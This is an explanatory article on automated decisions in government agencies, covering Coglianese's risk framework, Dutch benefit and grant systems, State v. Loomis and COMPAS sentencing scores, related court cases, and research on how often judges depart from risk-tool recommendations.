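# Automated decisions in government agencies: how the software's role and the stakes shape public acceptance and legal challenge

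## What it means for an agency to automate a decision

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or help make, official decisions about particular people and firms, such as whether a claimant receives a disability benefit, how large a student's grant should be, or whether a driver owes a fine. Some agencies have used computers for this work since the 1960s. The early programs applied written rules to data that clerks typed in. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make estimates about new ones.

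Some of these systems run for years with hardly a complaint, while others bring lawsuits and public anger. The legal scholar Coglianese (2020) expected the risk of such opposition to depend on how far the software determines what the agency does and on how much is at stake. He wrote his report, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. His account fits *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge weigh a computed risk score because the score did not determine the sentence.

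### One claim, handled three ways

Maria Lund, an invented claimant, is a warehouse packer who applies for a disability benefit after a year off work with a back injury. The law in this example, which is close to the American one, grants the benefit to people who can do neither their old job nor any other substantial work that suits their age, education and experience.

Suppose first that the agency uses decision support, in which an official weighs the software's output with other information before deciding. A caseworker collects Lund's medical records, telephones her doctor and types the facts into a program. The program compares her file with several thousand old claims and estimates that 70 per cent of claimants with similar files met the test. The caseworker considers that figure alongside the doctor's letter and applies the legal test himself. He may set the estimate aside without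 asking anyone, and he signs the decision and writes the reasons.

With a default output, the software's result takes effect unless an official changes it. Lund now fills in a web form, and the software retrieves her hospital records and past earnings. It then applies a designer's version of the rule, which assigns set points for being unable to stand for an hour and for being unable to lift ten kilos, and requires a refusal for anyone who scores below fifteen. Lund scores twelve. Her refusal sits in the caseworker's queue for five days, during which he can open the file and override the result, meaning replace it with a different one. If he does nothing, the refusal letter goes out with his name at the bottom.

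A final automated decision takes effect without any official judging the individual case. The form, the records and the fifteen-point threshold are the same as before, but there is no caseworker's queue. The letter reaches Lund within minutes and carries the name of the agency's director, who knows nothing about her case. Nobody can change the result before it takes effect, and an official will read Lund's file only if she objects afterwards. This makes the claimant, rather than a caseworker, responsible for catching an error, though she may be ill or may not know which of her answers lost her the points.

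Coglianese calls the same three roles input, default and decision. He writes about machine learning, but the roles do not depend on the technique. He uses *Loomis* as an example even though the scoring tool in that case did not learn from data the way machine learning does.

An official's signature does not reliably show who made a decision. By the early 1980s, officials in the Dutch student grants department were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In practice, they "merely pressed a button", according to the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. The system was officially decision support, but its proposals were much closer to default outputs.

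Several pressures can lead an agency there. A caseworker with two hundred files a day cannot open them all. His screen may show Lund's twelve points but not the answers behind them. He can agree with the software in one click, but overriding it may require a written reason and a supervisor's consent. People also tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

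An output is determinative when it settles the outcome, in law or in practice. The less an official's judgement changes results, the more determinative the output is. Rare overrides alone do not prove that an output is determinative, since a good program and a careful official would often agree. One would need to know what the official would have decided without the output, and agencies seldom collect that information.

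### How discretion moved to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis used the history of two Dutch agencies, one of them the grants department, to describe a wider change in government. They started with the street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an agency whose front-line staff deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over what each one gets. Before computers, the grants department fitted that description well. Its officers knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department, after seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

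In the 1960s the agency began to mechanise data storage and the printing of decisions. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the earlier steps, which left officers less room for judgement. In 1986 a new statute set out the assessment in detail, and the agency replaced the officers with form processors, who typed in what students had written. The computer then produced and printed the decision, and a person looked at the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 the agency moved towards what they call a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants enter their own data and other agencies' databases supply the rest. The remaining staff design and manage systems, answer questions or handle objections.

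Traffic enforcement changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. After that year cameras recorded the number plate and a central collection agency issued a fixed fine with no human intervention. Previously, a driver who could show that a road sign had been missing had a chance of a lower fine, but neither the law nor the organisation allowed for this under the new system.

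These labels describe organisations and do not exactly match the three ways of handling Lund's claim. Bovens and Zouridis count the grants agency of 1986 as screen-level, with partial human involvement, because staff still handled the forms, though such involvement can be just typing. No official judged an application before the result went out, so each grant was already a final automated decision.

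Their more important point is that discretion passed from the officers to system designers, legal staff and programmers, who had to choose definitions and give vague terms a fixed meaning. In Lund's case, the designer who set the threshold at fifteen points decided what "any other substantial work" means for every claimant at once. In a real case, the designers of the Dutch grants system wrote one reading of the travel-expenses rules into the software, and the administrative court later rejected that reading.

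Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits as well as drawbacks in the change. A program cannot look out of the window to see who has come by car, and they cited research that found better legal quality in decisions that expert systems fully supported. They limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. They argued that automation is easiest where the law has an if/then form, as a speed limit does. Lund's test, which involves judging what work would suit her, fits that form much less well, and a points scale only hides the difficulty.

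### Stakes, and a grid for comparing systems

The stakes of a decision depend on how badly a wrong one harms the person, how hard it is to reverse, and how many people it affects. Severity is the easiest to see, since losing an income is worse than a small fine and a year in prison is worse than either. Reversibility depends partly on time. If Lund wins her appeal after fourteen months, the agency can pay her the arrears, but it cannot give back the flat she lost in the meantime. The number of people affected matters because of the shift from caseworkers to designers. A caseworker who misreads the rule gets his own files wrong, whereas a misplaced threshold affects everyone near it until somebody notices.

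The three do not always move together. A speeding fine is small and refundable, and a fault in the system that issues it may reach hundreds of thousands of drivers. Any division into "high" and "low" stakes is therefore rough, though still useful for comparing systems:

| | Decision support | Default output | Final automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Software that sorts public comments on a proposed rule for staff to read | Postal software that reads handwritten addresses; a postal worker can redirect the letter | A chatbot that resets passwords for an agency's own staff |
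| **High stakes** | A risk score that a judge weighs in sentencing | Dutch student grants in the early 1980s, as officials handled them in practice | A system that grants or refuses commercial pilots' licences (hypothetical) |

The arrangement and most of the examples come from Coglianese. He coloured his version like a traffic signal, from green for the lowest risk of litigation to red for the highest.

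His advice to agencies on choosing between officials and machine learning starts with preconditions and ends with the grid. The agency must be able to state its objective mathematically, it must have data on many similar cases, and the people in those data must still resemble the people to whom the system will apply. Reading X-rays to see whether a miner qualifies for black lung benefits might meet these conditions. Judging whether an asylum seeker has a well-founded fear of persecution probably would not, because the circumstances vary too much between cases.

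The next step is to compare outcomes with the status quo, first on accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, then on the effects on the people who use the system and on the wider public. The system has to improve on the status quo but need not be perfect, and the human decisions it is compared with can be poor. In *Algorithm versus Algorithm*, a talk on the same work, Coglianese (2021) said that some US disability judges grant benefits in 90 per cent of their cases and others in only 10 per cent, though the cases reach them more or less at random. He advises agencies to rate each option on each criterion without converting everything into money. If a system saves time but makes more errors against a racial group that has historically suffered discrimination, putting both effects in the same unit may be neither meaningful nor justifiable.

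The last group of criteria concerns the risk of lawsuits and of "public or political controversy". Other things being equal, Coglianese expects software that only supplies an input to be easier to defend in court, and so less likely to be challenged there, than software that sets a default or makes the decision. He expects public resistance to follow the same pattern. Lower stakes also mean lower risk, other things being equal. Elsewhere in the report he writes that adopting machine learning "merely as an additional input" will be less of a challenge for administrators than replacing officials with it. He still argues that high stakes may be the best reason to use determinative software if it is markedly more accurate, provided that the agency plans carefully, tests the system and involves the public where appropriate.

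In a later version of the framework, *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) treat the same two factors as determining how much justification an agency needs to satisfy legislators, courts and the public. They describe the software's role as the degree to which it "overrides human decision-making". They also concede that software handling valuable licences or permits carries some risk of controversy even when it only informs officials.

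This forecast is based on legal doctrine and a few examples, and there is not yet much data on which systems ended up in court to test it against. It also measures risk to the agency rather than harm to the public. People who have lost their income may be the least able to hire a lawyer, so a harmful system can go unchallenged for a long time and look safe on the grid.

### What a court examines

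People who sue usually seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency acted within its powers, followed fair procedure and gave adequate reasons. The court does not normally decide the claim afresh. In Lund's case, it might ask whether the statute allows the agency to refuse people based on a points score, whether she had a proper chance to put her side, and whether "twelve points" adequately explains the refusal. The Dutch ruling on travel expenses concerned the first question, the content of the law. Under US federal law, an agency that denies a request must promptly notify the person and briefly state its grounds, as Open Casebook's *Adjudication* notes. Courts can also set aside a decision that is arbitrary or capricious.

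In the United States, the constitutional right to procedural due process entitles people to fair procedure, such as notice and a chance to respond, before or after the state takes away their liberty or property. The test for how much procedure a person can demand comes from a dispute over disability benefits. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and invited him to send more information. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency stood by its finding, the Social Security Administration accepted it, and the payments stopped. Eldridge sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing before losing his benefits.

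The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two, as the legal reference site FindLaw records. The justice who wrote for the majority, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for courts to weigh:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of any extra safeguards;
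- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would require.

To assess the private interest, Powell compared Eldridge with the claimants in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare. Welfare recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited, but disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and a claimant who eventually won would receive full back-payment. Still, the wait exceeded a year, and Powell counted the possible length of a wrongful loss as part of the private interest. The legal test thus already included severity and reversibility, two of the three elements of stakes.

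He reasoned that a hearing would reduce errors less in disability cases, which were usually based on doctors' written reports, than in welfare cases that hung on a witness's credibility. He added that due process rules depend on the risk of error across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That standard suits software well, because an agency can measure a program's average error rate.

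Coglianese goes further, arguing that private interests stay the same whoever decides and that machine learning tends to cut both errors and costs, so the test often comes down to which process is more accurate. This reasoning supports his wider conclusion that US administrative law contains no inherent bar to full automation. But he passes rather quickly over the second half of the second factor, the value of additional safeguards. A system can be more accurate than the officials it replaced and still make mistakes that a letter and a chance to reply would catch at little expense. Eldridge received a letter, a right to see his file and time to answer before his payments stopped. If the agency ended Lund's benefit by an instant automated notice, she would have none of these protections, and the ruling against Eldridge would be weak support for the agency.

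A court can uphold a system that the public dislikes. An authority has normative legitimacy when people have good reason to accept its decisions, and perceived legitimacy when they do accept them. Justice Felix Frankfurter considered both in 1951, in a passage that the reference article *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil* reproduces. He defended notice and a chance to reply as the best way of finding the truth and of "generating the feeling, so important to a popular government, that justice has been done". One kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. Lund might accept an unlawful refusal because the letter looked official, or resent a correct one because nobody had spoken to her. Surveys and protests are evidence of perceived legitimacy, while a system's lawfulness and accuracy bear on normative legitimacy.

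## State v. Loomis: a risk score may inform a sentence but not determine it

Coglianese's example of software that only informs a decision is State v. Loomis, which began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. In 2013 the state charged Eric Loomis with five offences and alleged that he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dismissed the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum of seventeen and a half years for the two offences Loomis had admitted.

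The trial judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which gives a judge background on an offender before sentencing. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report included an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS compares information from an offender's criminal file and an interview with data on other offenders. It then shows the risks of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general, and of violent reoffending as bars on a scale of one to ten. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three.

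At the sentencing hearing the prosecutor cited the three high scores among the reasons for a heavier sentence. Horne reviewed the offences and Loomis's record and treatment needs, and told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his history on supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Horne imposed consecutive sentences of two years in prison and two under supervision for fleeing the officer, and four years in prison and three under supervision for taking the car, for a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

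A court sentenced Loomis, but Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had chosen the tool, COMPAS, in 2012 to help its own staff place, supervise and treat offenders. The department cautioned in Loomis's presentence report that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Loomis had a lawyer, a hearing before the decision, a judge who gave his reasons aloud, and an appeal. A benefits claimant often has much less protection when a caseworker reads a score, so the ruling applies to agencies only by analogy.

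### Three due process claims

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and called a forensic psychologist, David Thompson, who testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison. He also said a judge could not tell how the program compared an offender with other people, or even which state those people lived in. Horne refused to hold a new hearing. The state's court of appeals sent the constitutional question directly to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which upheld the sentence in July 2016 without dissent. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the main opinion.

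Loomis's broadest claim was that using the scores violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, since he could not check them because Northpointe keeps its formula a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence after the judge had used part of a presentence report that the defence never saw. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

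The evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending was mixed. New York's criminal justice agency found the general reoffending scale satisfactory in 2012, with 71 per cent accuracy. Researchers reporting to California's prison department in 2007 found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among that state's prisoners. A second Californian study, in 2010, found the tool reliable, but only the general scale, not the violence scale, reached the conventional minimum for predictive accuracy. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. Bradley wrote that the court was not able to judge the science, and she responded by requiring a warning to judges.

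Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. COMPAS predicts how groups behave, much as an insurer estimates the accident rate of young drivers without knowing which of them will crash. According to the corrections department's own guidance, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Bradley accepted that a sentence would raise due process problems if such a score were the determinative factor. But she reasoned that, as one factor among several, the score gave the judge more information and so helped him fit the sentence to the person. She expected judges to depart from the score when it did not suit the individual, and noted that the department expected its own staff to disagree with it in about 10 per cent of cases.

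Loomis's remaining claim concerned gender. He believed that COMPAS treated being male as raising risk, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Because the formula was secret, the court could not tell which account was right, and Bradley decided the claim without resolving that question. Both sides agreed that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both sexes. In Bradley's view, using gender to improve accuracy has no discriminatory purpose. Loomis also failed to show that Horne had actually relied on gender. He had not invoked the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, under which the US Supreme Court has rejected even accurate generalisations about the sexes. In 1976 it struck down a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, though Oklahoma, which had passed the law, had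 statistics to support the difference.

### What a judge may and may not do with the score

Bradley set out a rule for later cases. A COMPAS score may be a relevant factor, though never the determinative one, when a judge is:

- diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative;
- assessing whether an offender can live safely and effectively under supervision in the community;
- setting the terms of probation or supervision, or the response when someone breaks them.

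A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in judging whether the offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. Bradley reasoned that COMPAS deals with treatment and the risk of reoffending, whereas a sentence also punishes past conduct and deters other people. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

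Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must also carry written warnings for the judge: Northpointe has kept the weighting secret; the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals; some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk; nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring; and its developers meant it for the corrections department, not for sentencing. The state has to update the warnings as research changes.

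The permitted and forbidden uses of the score nearly conflict on the question that mattered most to Loomis, whether he would get prison or probation. For many defendants, deciding that community supervision would be unsafe amounts to deciding on prison. If "determine" means only "settle", a judge may give the score some weight in choosing between prison and probation, but then the separate limit on community supervision adds little. If it means "decide with the help of", Horne seems to have broken the rule, since he cited the risk tools while ruling out probation. Bradley applied the looser reading to the facts. She found that the score had not been determinative on prison, severity or supervision, and did not ask whether it had played any part.

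Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but was concerned that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may constitutionally consider a score by weighing it with other factors, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it. Her distinction clarifies what decision support requires, though a judge who says "I considered the score" may have relied on it.

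### The judge's word that the score made no difference

The result depended heavily on what Horne said after the sentencing, at the hearing on Loomis's motion. He explained that he had first weighed the usual factors and then turned to COMPAS, which supported his evaluation, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. Bradley accepted this and concluded that he had given the assessment "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer also conceded at oral argument that he would not be contesting the sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS. He argued that considering the score was an error in itself, whatever other grounds Horne had.

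The record gives fair support to Horne's claim that he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk scores. Loomis had a long criminal record and was on supervision when the incident happened, and Horne believed the prosecution's account of the shooting. A judge could easily have refused probation on those grounds alone. But Horne made the claim when Loomis was challenging his decision. He had also seen the three scores before sentencing, and nobody can redo a judgement as if he had never seen them. At the sentencing, he had listed the risk tools among his reasons.

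The score is also weak corroboration because COMPAS computes risk largely from criminal history, according to Northpointe's own guide, and Horne had just reviewed that history himself. The formula may add something if it weighs the same facts better than a judge would, but it can also make a conclusion feel more certain than the evidence warrants.

Only Horne could say what sentence he would have given without the score, and the Wisconsin court had no way to test his answer. The court found that the score had not changed the sentence and upheld it, so it did not have to decide whether a judge could deny probation because of three high risk scores. Since judges must give independent reasons for a sentence, a judge in that position could probably use the score only to choose between outcomes that the other facts already justified.

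### The petition to the US Supreme Court

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and the justices ordered Wisconsin to respond, which happens in perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of cases according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General* (2017). The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) framed the question as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. In March 2017 the justices invited the federal government to give its view.

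The Department of Justice advised the U.S. Supreme Court not to hear the case in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in May 2017. It wrote that risk assessments at sentencing raise new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention in a future case. It considered this case unsuitable because the score had served narrow purposes, the Wisconsin court had not established how COMPAS uses gender, and any error was probably harmless given what Horne had said. The Court denied the petition on 26 June 2017. A denial is not a ruling on the merits, so the Wisconsin decision binds only courts in that state, though it may persuade judges elsewhere.

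### Warnings that may not work, and weights that nobody can check

The written warnings are the main safeguard for later defendants, but a *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that they are unlikely to change how judges treat a score. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" doesn't learn how serious the questions are or how much to discount the score. Most judges could not work that out themselves, because the method is secret and the subject is technical. They are also under pressure to use the tools, which professional bodies endorse and some states require. And people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it, so a judge may lengthen a sentence without noticing the score's influence.

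Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome in *Loomis*, had also complained that the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required a sentencing judge to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses, and relevance to the defendant. Unlike the majority's rule, this would force the judge to engage with the warnings. It would also require a busy trial judge to evaluate a tool that seven justices had struggled to understand even with full briefing.

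Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a reprint of a report by the news organisation ProPublica, likewise described the court's instructions as possibly hard for judges to follow. The evidence for this was indirect, because the *Harvard Law Review* comment draws on general research about anchoring and deference to algorithms, and nobody had yet studied judges who had received these particular warnings. Experiments can measure how often officials depart from a score. The comment also acknowledges that judges without scores have long guessed at the risk of reoffending from intuition, which may be less accurate and is harder to inspect. It proposes excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies exist.

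The second main criticism is that a defendant can check the formula's inputs but not how it weighs them. If Loomis had been arrested eleven times and the form said twelve, he could have had the mistake corrected. But if the formula gave arrests too much weight compared with convictions, or in effect counted the same episode twice, neither he nor the judge could have known. Telling the judge that the score might be wrong for some unknown reason does not replace an argument about why it is wrong.

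The Department of Justice brief contains the best reply. Federal lawyers argued that due process at sentencing protects a defendant against false facts he had no chance to correct, but not against questionable inferences from correct facts. Federal judges may receive a confidential recommendation from the probation officer who wrote the presentence report, and appeal courts have allowed this as long as the defendant can see the facts behind it. On this view, the COMPAS score resembles that recommendation, and a defendant can still argue that it deserves little weight because of other evidence about him.

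The comparison has limits, because a flaw in a formula, unlike one officer's poor judgement, affects everyone in the state with a similar record. The federal lawyers admitted that a secret method might contain a flaw that a defendant could not effectively counter with other evidence. They thought that due process might require more if a defendant could not see the inputs, or if the score fed into a sentencing matrix or set a presumptive term, one that applies unless the judge finds a reason to depart from it. A score used that way would be close to a default output. Their defence of secrecy therefore depends on the score having little influence. If it had more, the case for publishing the formula would be strong, particularly as Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed publicly available tools. A court that weighed Powell's three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* would have to consider the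 burden of publication on the government, and those states' tools suggest that the burden is bearable.

### The dispute over racial error rates

Loomis had told the court that racial discrimination was not at issue in his appeal, but Bradley included race in the warnings because of an analysis ProPublica had published two months earlier. It compared COMPAS scores with later offending for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. White defendants were more likely to get a low rating and then reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and in October 2016 Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in the *Washington Post* that the evidence of bias was not that clear.

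The two sides were largely measuring different things. ProPublica started with people who did not reoffend and asked how many of them had received a high rating. Northpointe and others started with people who had received a given rating and asked whether black and white defendants with that rating reoffended equally often. A tool can pass the second test and fail the first, as an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows:

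| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 600, of whom 420 reoffend (70%) | 200, of whom 140 reoffend (70%) |
| Rated low risk | 400, of whom 80 reoffend (20%) | 800, of whom 160 reoffend (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (about 9%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 300 (about 53%) |

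A high rating means a 70 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups. But a member of group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one, because group A reoffends more often and the tool gives more of that group a high rating. Unless two groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly, it cannot give ratings the same meaning in both groups and also make false high ratings and false low ratings equally likely in both. A better formula would shrink the gap without removing it. The measured rates of reoffending may also be biased, because arrest records partly reflect where the police look for crime, and a better formula would not correct that bias.

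Which measure matters more for fairness depends on what the rating does to people. If a high rating leads to prison, it harms people who would not have reoffended, and ProPublica's measure shows how unequally that harm falls on black and white defendants. A judge sentencing one defendant is more likely to want to know what that person's rating means, which makes Wisconsin's warning about race hard to act on. A judge who discounted high scores only for black defendants would be sentencing partly by race, which the Constitution forbids. Discounting all high scores equally would treat the two groups alike but leave much of the gap in place. The people who choose and test the tool should correct the gap before any hearing takes place.

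### How other courts have treated offender scores

The Indiana Supreme Court had adopted a similar rule six years earlier, with far more enthusiasm, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The trial judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended, and mentioned his high score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). A probation officer completes this questionnaire about an offender's record, work, family, companions and attitudes. The Supreme Court held that such scores may help a judge decide how someone serves a sentence, for example on probation or in a treatment programme, but may not count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or determine the sentence's overall length.

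One reason was that the officer filling in the LSI-R makes subjective ratings that a judge might disagree with. Another was that the developers wrote in the manual that the instrument was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". On the same day, the justices told a defendant with a relatively low score that it did not count as a mitigating circumstance either (excerpted in Indiana Courts, 2010). They required no warnings like Wisconsin's and encouraged judges to use the tools. They also rejected the objection that a score merely repeats facts already in evidence, since sentencing evidence often overlaps. That is a sound reason to admit a score, but a score that repeats other evidence does not independently support the judge's view.

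As in Wisconsin, the justices found that other evidence independently supported the sentence. The court reporter had left punctuation out of the transcript, so the justices could not tell whether the trial judge had called Malenchik's risk of reoffending high because of his LSI-R score or for other reasons.

A Kansas case had the opposite outcome. John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, an offence for which the state's guidelines presumed probation. The judge had to decide whether court staff or community corrections, a separate programme, would supervise him. State law allowed community corrections only for people whom the LSI-R rated as moderate risk or above, and Walls scored high. His lawyer pointed out that Walls had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked to see the completed questionnaire. The trial judge released only the cover page, which gave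 total scores under general headings, and sent Walls to community corrections.

In June 2017 the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence in *State v Walls*. The judges held that state law entitled the defence to the whole assessment, and that withholding it breached procedural due process. Because the statute required the trial judge to rely on the score, Walls needed a real chance to contest its accuracy. They ordered the lower court to hand over the questions, the answers and the number assigned to each, but not proprietary material. Under the Kansas Legislature's *2024 Kansas Statutes* (2024), these assessments are still open to the parties but not to the public.

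Walls won and Loomis lost, although Walls had much less at stake. He faced a stricter form of probation with an underlying seven-month prison term, while Loomis had a six-year prison sentence. This fits Coglianese's view that the software's role matters as well as the stakes, since the Kansas score gave the judge an option that was otherwise unavailable. The comparison is imperfect because Loomis had seen his 21 questions and answers, while Walls had seen none of his. The Kansas opinion is also unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, and the judges could have decided the case on the statute alone.

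In *State v. Gordon* and *State v. Guise*, both decided in 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court declined to consider due process objections to a risk tool because neither defendant had raised them before the sentencing judge. A lawyer who doesn't object to the use of a risk tool at the sentencing hearing may lose the chance to challenge it later.

The Supreme Court of Canada addressed the quality of the tools more directly in *Ewert v. Canada*, also in 2018. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that the psychological and actuarial tests the federal prison service used to assess the risk of reoffending and other traits had not been shown to be reliable for Indigenous people. The court rejected his constitutional claims but held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about offenders. The service had known of the concern for years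 but kept using the tests without researching whether it was justified. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. The ruling made the agency responsible for checking the tests it had chosen, whereas in Wisconsin the lack of a local validation study led only to a warning in the presentence report, and the state could keep using COMPAS.

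## How often officials depart from what the software says

Nobody could check Judge Horne's statement that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the COMPAS scores. Researchers can answer that question only across thousands of cases, by comparing those in which officials had a score with similar ones in which they had none. Economists and statisticians have done this for bail, sentencing and child protection in several American states. Their results bear on *Loomis* because the ruling relies on judges to weigh the score and sometimes reject it. A judge who never rejected it, or rejected it in the wrong cases, would give a defendant little protection.

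Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts, that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. He treats these effects separately from accuracy because a tool can predict crime better than judges do without changing their decisions. The effects varied, from a Wisconsin county where the score barely changed bail decisions to Kentucky, where judges demanded money bail much less often once the state recommended doing so.

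### What happens on either side of a cut-off

The override rate, the share of the software's outputs that officials replace, is a weak measure of how much the software influences them. A low rate may only mean that officials and the software agree.

A better method, called a regression discontinuity design, uses the cut-offs that most tools contain. Suppose a program recommends prison for anyone who scores fifteen or more. Defendants who score fourteen are much like those who score fifteen, so judges who ignored the recommendation would imprison both groups at about the same rate. If 40 per cent of the fourteens and 46 per cent of the fifteens go to prison, the recommendation accounts for the six-point jump. No jump would mean that the recommendation had no effect near the cut-off, and a jump from nought to 100 per cent would mean that it determined the outcome of every case there. The method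 fails if the people filling in the forms adjust scores to move defendants across the cut-off, so researchers check whether scores bunch on one side of it and whether defendants' ages or criminal records change abruptly there.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, applied the method to felony sentencing in Virginia. The state had abolished parole in 1994 and wanted to free prison beds by keeping a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. From July 2002, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a points sheet for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. The points depended on age, sex, employment, marital status, the offense and criminal record. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet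 recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Judges could ignore this recommendation without giving a written reason, because either sentence complied with the guidelines.

Defendants just above the cut-off, who had no tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. Yet judges followed the recommendation in only 44 per cent of the cases in which the box was ticked. The score determined whether roughly six in every hundred defendants near the cut-off were locked up, even though the high override rate alone would suggest that judges were deciding independently. Nobody could identify those defendants, and each judge could have said in good faith, as Horne did, that the score was only one factor.

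The overall rate of imprisonment for these offenders did not change, which suggests that judges became harsher towards people without a recommendation as they became more lenient towards people with one. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, but they claimed only that there was no robust evidence of a decline.

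Judges departed from the score partly because they had aims that the score did not reflect. Being under 30 added thirteen points, more than the nine for having been in prison or jail five or more times as an adult. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame, and they were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores. The tool raised the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, whereas full compliance with its recommendations would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. These judges were exercising the discretion that *Loomis* expects of them, and some of their departures served a legitimate purpose.

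### Recommendations and blame

Kentucky's bail decisions show why a recommendation can matter more than the prediction behind it. Within a day of a person's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge usually decided bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether a points checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law required officers to mention the risk level and recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

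Megan Stevenson first studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail but that only slightly more people got out of jail, and that judges returned to their old habits over time. A large change in bail terms can free few people, partly because defendants who can pay money bail would get out even if it weren't waived.

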